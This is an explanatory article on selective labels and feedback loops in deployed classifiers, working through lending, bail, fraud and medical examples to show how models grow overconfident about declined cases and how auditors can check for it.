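# Selective labels and feedback loops in deployed classifiers: why models become overconfident about the cases they decline

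## When a decision prevents the outcome from being seen

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, usually by first computing a score, such as how likely an applicant is to repay a loan or how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. Its developers train it on past cases whose outcomes, called labels, are known. In many organisations, the decisions based on the score also determine which cases get a label. A bank, for example, finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Data in which outcomes appear only for cases that received one particular decision are said to have selective labels. If the bank trains its next model on the loans it made, the current model's decisions determine the next model's training data. This feedback loop can leave a model overconfident about the people the bank turns away, with predicted probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the evidence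 warrants.

### One loan application

When someone applies for a loan, the bank records features such as income, existing debts, years in the present job and missed payments. A model trained on earlier loans uses these to estimate the probability of repayment, which for this applicant is 0.71. The bank compares that score with a threshold that depends on how much it could gain or lose. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the simplest form of the calculation, in which a loan that is repaid earns 1 − c, a loan that fails costs c, and a refusal counts as zero. At repayment probability p, the expected return on lending is p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c, which simplifies to p − c, so a bank that knew p would lend whenever p exceeded c. If c is 0.8, the expected return on this loan is −0.09, and the bank refuses it.

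Another applicant, scored at 0.86, gets the loan and repays it, and the bank records the outcome. The refused applicant's row has features, a score and a decision but no outcome, so the bank drops it when retraining the model. People with those features may repay 85% of the time. If so, the bank is losing good business, and many of its refusals are false declines (declined cases that would have turned out well). The bank cannot tell from its accounts which refusals were false declines and which saved it money. Wei calls the cost of rejection "unknowable" for this reason.

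Some notation helps from here on. Let X stand for the features, Y for the outcome (1 if the applicant repays, 0 if not) and A for acceptance (1 if the bank lends, 0 if it declines). A model trained on past loans estimates P(Y=1 | X, A=1), the repayment rate among people with features X whom the bank accepted. The decision about a new applicant needs P(Y=1 | X), the rate among everyone with those features. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, stress that these are answers to different questions, since the training data contain only people about whom somebody had already made a favourable or unfavourable guess. The two quantities are related as follows:

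P(Y=1 | X) = P(A=1 | X) · P(Y=1 | X, A=1) + P(A=0 | X) · P(Y=1 | X, A=0)

The bank can work out every term from its records except the last, the repayment rate of the people it refused.

### Where the problem occurs

Lending is the standard example. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that testing a credit model on the available data measures its error only on approved borrowers. In payment fraud, a blocked payment never leads to a chargeback (the reversal a cardholder obtains by disputing a charge), or to the months without a dispute that would have shown it was legitimate. In a study of bail decisions, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, but had outcomes only for those whom judges released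 before trial, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. A definite diagnosis of heart disease often requires angiography, an X-ray examination through a catheter, but Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, note that most emergency patients never have the procedure. The operator of a spam filter learns that a genuine message went to the junk folder only if the recipient finds it there and reports it.

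Outcomes can also be missing for the cases that looked harmless. An insurer sends suspicious claims to an investigator and pays the rest, so it learns the truth about the claims it flagged and little about those it let through. Wei notes that police discover crimes in the areas where they have deployed officers. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County that receives over 15,000 calls a year. The records show whether a child went into care within 730 days, but only for calls that a worker had chosen to investigate. The algebra is the same in these cases, with A=1 now meaning "investigated", but the hidden errors are fraud, crime or abuse that nobody looked for, rather than good applicants who were refused. Medical testing also has this form, since the untested are mostly patients whom doctors thought were well.

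Card fraud detection shows both patterns in one system. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a detector that raises a small fixed number of alerts a day. Investigating each alert produces a label. Transactions without an alert get a fraud label only if the customer complains, and *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) adds that some customers rarely check their statements. An auditor of such a system has to check for missed fraud as well as wrongly blocked payments.

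### The name and its predecessors

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues gave the problem its current name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). They wanted to compare predictive models with human judges, but the judges' decisions had determined which outcomes could be observed. Their leading example was bail. They proposed a method that uses differences between decision-makers, and tested it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) uses the same name for any evaluation whose data come from the decision system that the evaluator hopes to improve.

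Medical researchers had encountered this problem decades earlier. A diagnostic test's apparent accuracy is distorted when doctors confirm the diagnosis only in selected patients, which medical statisticians call verification bias. Schubert and colleagues credit Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) and Begg and Greenes (1983) with early work on it. Econometricians call the problem sample selection. James Heckman developed that subject in the 1970s through work on wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. The credit industry's remedy is reject inference, which assigns estimated outcomes to declined applicants.

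De-Arteaga and colleagues class selective labels as a special case of sample selection. A survey may lose respondents for many reasons, but with selective labels, an outcome goes unobserved because of someone's prediction of that outcome. Accepted and declined cases are therefore likely to differ in what the model is supposed to estimate.

### Late, recoverable and non-existent labels

An empty outcome cell can mean that the label is still pending, that someone could still obtain it, or that no label exists. These cases need different responses, but a database often stores them the same way.

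Late labels are common in fraud work. In a real detection system described in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), the issuer had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Training a model on yesterday's transactions and treating the unreported ones as genuine would therefore mislabel most of yesterday's fraud. Clinical labels can lag by months or years, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). Waiting for the labels solves the problem, but the evidence is then old. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) fills in missing labels with the model's own predicted probabilities until the true labels arrive, so the interim estimate is only as good as those probabilities.

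Other labels can still be collected, but only with extra work. An untested patient either has the disease or does not, and a doctor could still order the test, although the answer may have changed by then. Someone could read the messages in a junk folder. A bank can usually find out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent by asking the cardholder if they tried to make it. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes a procedure in which the system picks events at random, with a known probability, and an analyst establishes the truth about them, including events the system would otherwise have blocked. Each audit uses some of the review capacity that automation was supposed to free.

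When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant neither repays it nor defaults on it, so there is no outcome to find. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes outcomes that depend on the decision from those that do not. Lending and bail outcomes depend on the decision, as do some medical ones. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients for whom the choice of treatment determines whether a recovery outcome ever appears, and relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened. Strictly speaking, only cases like these are unlabelable. An organisation cannot obtain their labels later at any expense, so to get such labels it has to accept some of the cases it would otherwise decline.

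*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) notes in a footnote that its mathematics covers both hidden and undefined labels. This is true of the formulas, since the algorithm is missing the label either way. But the difference matters to the person running the system, because an audit after the decision could reveal a hidden label but not an undefined one.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

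The harm from missing labels depends on why they are missing. Suppose a bank has money for 500 loans a month and serves qualifying applicants in order of arrival. Two people with identical recorded features apply, one on the 3rd and one on the 29th, and the bank refuses the later one because the money has run out. If late-month applicants are otherwise no different, knowing about the refusal doesn't help predict repayment once the features are known. Statisticians call such labels missing at random, meaning that given the features X, whether a label is missing does not depend on the outcome Y. The phrase misleads many people, because under this definition the refused applicants may well still be poorer or more indebted on average, as long as the recorded features capture the difference. Under this condition, P(Y=1 | X, A=0), the unknown term in the formula above, equals P(Y=1 | X, A=1), which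 is known.

Labels are missing not at random when the decision-maker used information that is related to the outcome but missing from the records. Schubert and colleagues simulate a medical example. Their models take an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as input, but some heart disease leaves the ECG normal. A doctor may still order angiography because of the patient's symptoms or a blood test. In the simulation, 90% of patients with the hidden disease have such a warning sign, compared with 10% of other patients. Doctors test 90% of patients with a sign, but only 5% of patients without one when the ECG is most reassuring.

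Put the hidden disease in 100 of every 1,000 patients with such an ECG, and these rates give the following:

| | With hidden disease | Without it | Share with hidden disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | about 82 | about 122 | 40% |
| Untested | about 18 | about 778 | 2% |

All 1,000 patients have the same ECG. A model trained on the tested patients would estimate a 40% risk for this ECG, although the true rate across all 1,000 is 10%. It would then apply the 40% estimate to untested patients, whose rate is 2%.

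Schubert and colleagues found a similar pattern in real patients. They trained three ECG models on catheterised patients to predict procedures that reopen or bypass a blocked artery. Among those patients, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 on AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above one without it (0.5 is guessing). Among untested patients, they scored between 0.381 and 0.478. The comparison is imperfect because untested patients had no angiography result, so the researchers had to substitute major cardiac events within 30 days. But a mismatched outcome would ordinarily pull the score towards 0.5. It less easily explains scores below 0.5, which mean that the models tended to rank patients with the outcome below those without it.

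### Overlap

Even if labels are missing at random, they don't help a model learn about kinds of case that are never labelled. Overlap, also called positivity, is the condition that every kind of case has some chance of being accepted, or P(A=1 | X=x) > 0 for every x that occurs. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that it often holds under selective labels, because the cases people find easiest to reject never enter the training data. In New Hampshire, for instance, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so a model of pre-trial behaviour there could have no such defendants to train on.

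A fixed threshold breaks overlap. If the bank lends at 0.80 and above, the acceptance probability is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The cases below it form a declined region, a part of the input space from which almost no labels come. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which the score is θx and the threshold is zero. Once the decision-maker deploys any positive θ, only cases with x = 1 yield outcomes, however many cases arrive. A model's outputs for the declined region are therefore extrapolated from other cases. Wei cites a result of Kilbertus and colleagues that a deterministic rule of this sort may keep later policies worse than they could be, whereas a rule with enough randomness allows the best policy to be learned.

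Pooling data from all earlier versions of a policy, as Valdrighi and colleagues do, reduces this problem a little. A kind of applicant then lacks labels only if every version refused it. A bank that used to lend at 0.70 has some old evidence about applicants between 0.70 and 0.80, though it may be less useful now that the economy has changed.

The two conditions, missing at random and overlap, are hard to satisfy together. A fully automatic threshold on the recorded features X satisfies missing at random because nothing else enters the decision, but it destroys overlap. Human judges tend to preserve overlap because they disagree with one another, but they also notice things that nobody records, which can violate missing at random. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates only under both conditions, with acceptance probabilities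 bounded away from zero. When a judge has seen more than the data contain, the paper gives a range of possible values instead, and only for certain measures of loss.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the applicants it scores at 0.8 repay. A model can rank applicants well without being calibrated. If it gave every future repayer 0.99 and every future defaulter 0.98, it would rank them perfectly but be useless for the bank's rule, which weighs a probability against a sum of money.

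Under selective labels, the observed frequencies come from accepted cases only. In the New York bail data, Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicted a 62.6% risk of failing to appear in court for the riskiest 1% of defendants. Judges released 48.5% of that group, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The model may have overstated the risk by about six percentage points, or the judges may have released the safer defendants using information missing from the records, in which case the model could be right about the group as a whole. In the formula for P(Y=1 | X), the released defendants contribute 0.485 × 56.3%, or about 27 percentage points, and the jailed ones contribute anywhere from 0 to 51.5, so the true rate for the whole group lies somewhere between 27% and 79%.

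In that case, nearly half the group was released. A bank with a hard cut-off at 0.80 can compare its predictions with repayments at 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, but it has no repayments to compare them with below the cut-off.

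## How a model becomes sure about cases it never sees resolved

Missing repayment data alone does not make a model wrong or confident about applicants below the cut-off. Critics of feedback loops often conflate three claims about these applicants. The first is that the model's errors persist because no outcomes arrive to correct them. The second is that the model's confidence is unwarranted. The third and strongest is that this confidence grows, so that each retraining makes the predicted probabilities more extreme without any new information about declined applicants.

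A model that starts out wrong by chance can stay wrong if its decisions cut off the labels that would correct it. A bank can therefore refuse good customers for years without being sure that they would default. The model becomes unjustifiably confident only if it applies conclusions from accepted cases to declined ones, or if the database stores declines as if they were outcomes. That confidence grows only if retraining keeps strengthening whatever produced it.

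### A bank that gives up on a good segment

Suppose a bank lends to a segment of applicants who all have the same recorded features, and 70% of them would repay. A repaid loan earns the bank as much as a failed loan costs it, so the bank breaks even at a repayment rate of 50%. The bank doesn't know the true rate, so it starts from a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s repayments and f defaults, its estimate is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). This is at least 50% as long as s is at least f, so the bank stops lending if defaults ever outnumber repayments. Refused applicants add nothing to s or f, so the estimate then stays below 50% and the bank never lends to the segment again.

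To find how likely this is, let p be the chance that a borrower repays, q = 1 − p the chance of a default, and r the probability that the balance, repayments minus defaults, ever falls one below its present level. If the next borrower defaults, this happens immediately. If the borrower repays, the balance must then fall by two, which happens with probability r². So r = q + pr², which has the solutions r = 1 and r = q/p. The same equation gives the probability that a gambler who starts with $1 and bets $1 at a time eventually goes broke. *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, a set of Columbia University lecture notes, proves that r = q/p when p is above 0.5 and r = 1 otherwise. With p = 0.7, the probability that the bank locks the segment out permanently is 0.3/0.7 = 3/7, or about 43%.

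Most lock-outs come early. In 30% of cases the first borrower defaults and the bank never lends to the segment again. The bank always detects a bad segment, where only 30% would repay, because defaults are certain to outnumber repayments there, after two and a half loans on average. False accepts lead to defaults that correct the error, but the bank gets no such evidence from false declines. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as a self-fulfilling false rejection loop, in which the applicants who could prove the model wrong never enter the training data.

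Making the first ten loans regardless of the results lowers the bank's chance of losing a segment, but how much depends on the segment. For the 70% segment, the chance drops from 43% to about 11%. For a segment with a true rate of 52%, it drops only from 92% to 86%, although the bank gives up very little by losing that segment because its loans would barely have been profitable.

Theorists call this a bandit problem, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options and sees only the result of the option chosen. A greedy learner, like the bank, always takes whichever option looks best so far. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) modelled customers who choose between two products after reading earlier reviews, and proved lower bounds on the probability that nearly all of them choose the worse one. The bounds cover customers who start from Beta priors, a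 family that includes the uniform prior, and update by Bayes' rule. Pessimistic customers, however pessimistic they are, have about as high a chance of failure as unbiased ones. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) summarises this line of work, noting that such failures remain substantially likely even when the greedy learner begins with many observations.

None of this makes the bank overconfident. Suppose its first borrower defaulted. Its estimate of the repayment rate is now one third, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.84, and it puts the chance that the segment is worth lending to at 25%. If true rates across segments are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the prior assumes, a quarter of the segments abandoned after a single default would have been profitable, so the 25% is accurate. The bank's estimate stays this uncertain because its lending rule considers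 only the estimate of one third, not the width of the interval, and so it stops lending to the segment.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described the same asymmetry in organisations. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. People and firms repeat what has worked, so they keep testing the options they overrate and stop testing the ones they underrate. This biases them against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or novel ones. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise adaptation weakens the bias but means staying longer with options that really are poor, which is the same tradeoff as in the ten unconditional loans.

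The effect also distorts averages. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that when an experimenter samples several options and favours those with better results, the average recorded for each option falls, in expectation, below its true mean. The proof rests on the mild assumptions that a better record never makes the experimenter less likely to choose an option, and that the results of an option they pass over do not affect their choice among the rest. The bias arises because an option with a lucky early run is sampled more, which pulls its average back towards the true mean, while an option with an unlucky run is sampled little and keeps its low average. In a simulation with three options, reported in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019), all three averages came out too low, even with methods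 that deliberately give under-tested options a chance.

The distortion is large in the lending example. If many banks each apply the same rule to their own customers from the 70% segment, about 57% of them keep lending and eventually record a repayment rate near 0.7. The others stop after recording more defaults than repayments, and most of them have a recorded rate of zero. The average recorded rate across all the banks settles at about 0.45, so someone relying on that average would conclude that the segment loses money, even though every bank's records are accurate.

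The bias appears even if the learner only samples an option less often after poor results. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) gives the example of a learner who samples twice from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then takes ten more samples if the first average is positive but only one more if it is negative. After the extra samples, a first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6, but a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3. The final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time. The same bias affects a bank that lends less to a segment it distrusts, but it wears off as loans accumulate, which cannot happen if the bank stops lending to that segment completely.

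Denrell also asks whether a Bayesian learner escapes, and the answer is partly yes. Averaged over everything such a learner might face, its beliefs are correct, which is why the bank's 25% was right. But when better early results lead to larger samples, most Bayesian learners still end up below the overall average, balanced by a minority who end up well above it. (Denrell proves this for normal distributions.)

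### When accepted cases can help

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, show that in problems with finitely many possibilities, a greedy learner has a positive probability of getting stuck if and only if there is a decoy. A decoy is a false description of the world that makes a bad action look best but is correct about what that action pays. A bank that believes the decoy takes the bad action, receives the return it expected, and has no reason to reconsider. For the 70% segment, "only 30% of these people repay" is a decoy, because refusal would be the best action if it were true, and refusal pays zero whether or not it is true. Selective labels make decoys common because a refusal always pays the same. The 30% segment has no decoy because the bad action there is lending. Once the bank knows that lending loses 0.4 per loan on average (counting a repaid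 loan as +1 and a failed one as −1), no description consistent with that fact can make lending look better than refusing.

But the probability of getting stuck may be very small, and the argument so far treats each segment separately. A real credit model covers all applicants at once, so repayments by accepted applicants also change its predictions for declined ones. This can rule decoys out. According to Slivkins and colleagues, greedy learning succeeds when outcomes depend linearly on the features and the cases are diverse enough. It may fail if the cases vary in only a few respects. If the model assumes only that similar cases have similar outcomes, greedy learning fails for almost every version of the problem. An error about declined applicants therefore persists only if the accepted cases don't provide enough information to correct it.

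*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) tested in a simulation how well a lender can learn from accepted applicants alone. The lender uses FICO credit scores and needs 70% of its loans repaid. It starts with a fixed minimum score, collects repayment data, fits a logistic regression and then uses the regression to decide who gets a loan. Lenient starting scores led to nearly optimal decisions. Starting scores of 650 or more led to essentially useless decisions, and collecting more data above the cut-off did not help. The paper also proves that a lender who starts out too strict never reaches the best policy if no update accepts a kind of applicant that the previous policy refused. Some common learning methods behave this way whenever they make no errors on their training data, because they change a decision only in response to an error,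 and wrongly declining an applicant produces no recorded error.

Accepted cases also help with declined ones only under an assumption, which the theory of Slivkins and colleagues makes, that the model can represent the true relationship. If it can't, the model still applies what it has learned from accepted cases to declined ones, and its predictions for them can become very confident but wrong.

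### Certainty from a missing intercept

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* shows how this happens using an example with two types of applicant. Each applicant has one feature x, which is −1 for 90% and 1 for the other 10%, and every applicant would repay. The model is a logistic regression without an intercept, so its estimated repayment probability is σ(θx) = 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where the slope θ ranges from 0 to a cap B. The bank lends whenever θx is at least 0.

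Suppose first that the bank somehow had everyone's outcomes. It would choose the slope that minimises the average log loss, the usual penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happened:

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ))

The derivative of this is σ(θ) − 0.1, which is positive for every allowed slope, so the best slope is 0 and the model gives everyone a 50% chance. The true chance is 100%, so this estimate is poor, though not confidently wrong, and it is the best the model can do within its limits.

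Now suppose the bank has deployed a model with any positive slope. It lends only to people with x = 1, and they all repay. The loss on this data is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls steadily as θ rises, so retraining pushes the slope all the way to B. With B = 5, the model gives accepted applicants a 99.3% chance of repaying and declined applicants a 0.7% chance. The bank's monitoring looks excellent. Compared with a slope of 0, the average loss on accepted cases has dropped from 0.69 to 0.007, while the loss across all applicants, which the bank cannot compute, has risen from 0.69 to 4.5. The paper uses the example to prove that one round of retraining on accepted cases can land as far from the full-data answer as the range of allowed parameters permits, even when applicants do not react to the model at all. (Its remedy is a robust form of retraining that assumes the worst about missing labels.)

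The 0.7% comes from the missing intercept. Without one, the estimate for x = −1 is always 100% minus the estimate for x = 1, so every repayment by an accepted borrower lowers the estimate for the people the bank declined. This link comes from the formula, and nothing in the data supports it.

In this version the model jumps to its cap in a single step. Its confidence grows gradually if we replace the cap with a penalty on large coefficients. Most software uses such a penalty, a technique called regularisation. If the bank has n accepted loans, all repaid, and minimises the total loss plus θ²/2, the best slope satisfies nσ(−θ) = θ, so the estimate for declined applicants is θ/n. Because θ grows only slowly with n, the estimate shrinks almost in inverse proportion to n. The table gives the estimate for several loan counts and shows what happens if the model has an intercept.

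| Accepted loans, all repaid | No intercept | Intercept, penalised like the slope | Intercept, not penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 50% | near 100% |
| 100 | 3.4% | 50% | near 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 50% | near 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.07% | 50% | near 100% |

With an intercept a, the estimate for accepted applicants depends on a + θ, and the repayments push that sum upwards. The estimate for declined applicants depends on a − θ, about which the repayments carry no information. If the penalty falls equally on both terms, it is smallest for a given sum when a and θ are equal, so a − θ is zero and the estimate for declined applicants is 50%. If the penalty spares the intercept, as a common default does, θ stays at zero and only the intercept rises, so declined applicants look as good as accepted ones. This is true here only because the example makes every applicant repay. If nobody with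 x = −1 could repay, the bank's data and all three columns would be the same.

The loop produces growing confidence only when the model's form ties declined cases to accepted ones and the fit keeps getting sharper as accepted cases accumulate. An auditor can check a simple model for this by refitting it on the same data with a different penalty or a different treatment of the intercept. If predictions for declined cases change a lot while those for accepted cases hardly change, the modeller's choices are producing the predictions for declined cases.

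### Neural networks outside their training data

In larger models, the architecture and regularisation determine the predictions outside the training data in ways that are harder to trace. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network to reproduce the function sin x between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. A network given x as its input had an error of about 0.3% inside the training range and 156% outside it. The same kind of network given sin x and cos x had an error of about 0.3% in both ranges. They also prove that if two processes differ on the training range by very little compared with the noise, no test on data from that range can reliably distinguish them, however much they differ elsewhere. Cross-validation, which scores a model on held-out parts of its own data, is one such test. A bank that uses it on accepted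 loans to choose between two models may learn nothing about which is better for declined applicants.

Many neural networks become more confident as inputs get further from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) explains why this happens in ReLU networks, a very common type built from units that replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear on each, and the outermost regions extend infinitely. An input that moves outwards along a straight line eventually enters one of these outermost regions and stays there. Unless the class scores change at identical rates, one class's score then pulls further ahead of the others, and its probability approaches 1 in almost every direction.

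Ordinary logistic regression can also become sure about cases it never sees resolved. Suppose a bank's accepted borrowers have missed at most two payments, and their log-odds of repaying are well described by 3 − 0.8m, where m is the number of missed payments. The estimated chance of repayment is 80% at m = 2. Extrapolating the same formula gives 14% at m = 6 and 0.7% at m = 10. Repayment may really fall that steeply, or it may level out at 60% because most people with many missed payments had just one bad year. The bank can't tell which, because it has no repayment data for people with more than two missed payments.

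The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without bound, so, as Hein and colleagues point out, it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. It is also less relevant to the many declined applicants who are close to the cut-off rather than far out in some unbounded direction. Hein and colleagues also show that radial basis function networks, which respond to an input according to its distance from stored examples, by contrast give all classes nearly equal probability far from the data.

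*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, a deep network's predictions also often approach a constant, close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. The two findings are compatible, and *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes both as the network extending whatever it was doing at the edge of its data, which may be a sloping line or a flat one. If 95% of accepted borrowers repay, the best guess without seeing the applicant is 95%, and a network that falls back on it will give that figure to people whom the bank has always refused. That prediction is as unsupported as 0.7% and probably errs in the other direction.

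### Refusals stored as failures, guesses stored as facts

The declined cases discussed so far have no recorded outcome, but data pipelines sometimes fill one in. For example, a payments company may label every blocked transaction as fraud, or a lender may code refusals and defaults with the same value. The model then trains on its own decisions as if they were observed outcomes.

When a bank records refused applicants as defaults, both the model's error and its confidence grow. Suppose 85% of a segment would repay, and the bank approves a share of the segment equal to its latest estimate, starting with everyone. The first round gives the right figure, 85%. In the second round the bank approves 85% of applicants and 85% of those repay, so the recorded repayment rate is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. The next rounds give 61% and 52%, and the tenth gives 20%. More applicants arrive each time, so the margin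 of error narrows. A calibration check won't reveal the fault if it uses the same records, because the test data also contains the false defaults.

*Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (Chen, Huang and Liu, 2026) analyses a related feedback loop in cloud computing. A provider forecasts demand and sets its capacity accordingly. When demand exceeds capacity, the provider learns only that capacity ran out. If it updates its forecast from the periods when it observed demand in full, it leaves out the busiest ones, and the paper proves that this lowers the forecast even if it starts out correct. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units and capacity starts at the true mean of 50. Demand in the fully observed periods then averages 25. A provider that relies on those periods alone will halve its capacity at every update. If it gives equal weight to old,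 complete records, capacity falls from 50 to 37.5, then to 34.4, and settles at 33.3, still below the true mean.

Models can also train on their own guesses. In self-training, a developer uses the current model to label the cases that have no label and then retrains on everything. Return to the bank whose first borrower defaulted, leaving an estimate of one third and a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.84. Suppose it now fills in 300 declined applicants according to that estimate, as 100 repayments and 200 defaults. The estimate is still one third, but the interval has shrunk to between 0.28 and 0.39, and the chance that the segment is profitable has gone from 25% to less than one in a million. All the new certainty comes from counting one default 300 times over. If the developer rounds each guess to the likelier outcome instead, all 300 become defaults and the estimate itself falls below 1%. (Pacchiano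 and colleagues turn the technique round, temporarily labelling new applicants as good so that the model accepts more of them.)

### When the error is optimism

A model trained on accepted cases can just as easily overestimate how well the declined cases would have turned out. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have identical recorded features, and each meets a loan officer. The officers judge 600 applicants to be sound, of whom 90% would repay, and 400 to be doubtful, of whom 50% would repay. They lend to 90% of the sound applicants and 10% of the doubtful ones, but don't record their impressions.

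| | Applicants | Would repay | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 580 | 506 | 87% |
| Declined | 420 | 234 | 56% |
| All | 1,000 | 740 | 74% |

A model that has only the recorded features will estimate 87% for anyone in this group. The true figure is 74% for the whole group and 56% for the people the officers turned away. As in the electrocardiogram example, labels are missing not at random. The estimates overstated risk for untested patients and understate it for refused borrowers, but both errors come from applying the outcomes of accepted cases to declined ones. Simulations of credit scoring also produce overly optimistic estimates for refused borrowers.

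The direction of the error therefore depends largely on who made the earlier decisions and what information they had. If skilled people used information that never reached the database, a lender should expect the model to be too optimistic about the applicants they refused, and more so the better their judgement was. If a fixed rule made the decisions from recorded features alone, selection doesn't add this bias, and the error depends on how the model extrapolates. A model that is linear in the log-odds is too pessimistic wherever the real relationship levels out. Decision trees are usually too optimistic, because they give a declined case the value of the nearest accepted group, and most declined cases are worse than that. A model is also likely to be too pessimistic when the lender judges small segments on their own short records, or when its database stores refusals as failures.

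These causes can combine. If a bank's officers screened well and its database codes some refusals as defaults, the resulting errors run in opposite directions. They may roughly cancel in the overall default forecast but remain large for particular groups.

Unlike pessimism, optimism leads to acceptances, which produce labels. Suppose the bank breaks even at 80% and replaces its officers with the model. It lends to all 1,000 applicants in the group, expects about 870 of them to repay, and gets 740. The bank loses money, but it now has outcomes for everyone, and the retrained model estimates the group's repayment rate at 74%. If the officers had kept a veto over the model's approvals, the data would have stayed filtered and the estimate would have stayed at 87%. At 74%, the bank declines the whole group, including the 600 sound applicants, whom it can no longer pick out. The estimate is correct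 when the bank makes it, but if the group's repayment rate later rises to 85%, the bank will have no new loans from which to learn of the change.

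## Checking whether a deployed classifier is affected

A bank can have any of these faults even when its routine model reports look good. Those reports usually test the model on held-out accepted loans, which were selected in the same way as the training data, so a good score is very little evidence of how well the model predicts for applicants the bank declines.

### What a validation score measures

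The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUC. For a loan model, each borrower who repaid is paired with each borrower who defaulted, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the repayer has the higher score, with ties counting as half. If three repayers scored 0.95, 0.90 and 0.82 and two defaulters scored 0.88 and 0.81, the repayer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. AUROC depends on how hard the pairs are to tell apart, and the lender's decisions determine which pairs exist.

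Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, measured this effect in a simulation. They generated 10,000 patients, used a model that gave each patient's exact risk, and hid some outcomes in five different ways. Every row of the table uses the same model. Positive predictive value is the share of patients flagged as positive who are actually positive.

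| Outcomes left visible | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Calibration plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.84 | 0.75 | Correct |
| A random half | 0.84 | 0.75 | Correct |
| Mostly uncertain cases | 0.68 | 0.63 | Correct |
| Mostly clear-cut cases | 0.91 | 0.85 | Correct |
| All negatives, half the positives | 0.84 | 0.61 | Risk looks overstated |
| All positives, half the negatives | 0.84 | 0.86 | Risk looks understated |

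AUROC changed but calibration did not when recorded features determined which labels were visible. The reverse happened when the outcome itself determined visibility. An auditor who checks only one of these metrics can therefore miss the problem.

Corbin and colleagues then trained three neural networks on real hospital records to predict whether a haematocrit, troponin or sodium test would be abnormal. They used 40,000 past tests to train each network and 10,000 tests from 2020 to evaluate them. In their simulated deployment, an alert advised the doctor to skip a test if the model was nearly sure of the result, so the easiest cases went unlabelled. AUROC on the remaining tests was up to 20% below the true value, which the researchers thought could lead a hospital to scrap a tool that worked. When they withheld a random 5% of the alerts and counted each of those tests 20 times, the estimate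 returned to the true value.

A score that falls after launch may only mean that the easy cases have left the data. To find out more, an auditor has to examine the decisions that produced the labels. There are six checks for this, which should be done in order because the later ones rely on the results of the earlier ones.

### Tracing the labels

For each value that can appear in the outcome column, the auditor records which event produces it and which decisions can prevent that event. These usually include decisions other than the model's. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) studies personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, where a repayment label exists only if the bank approved the application and the applicant accepted the terms, so some labels are missing because the applicant declined the loan.

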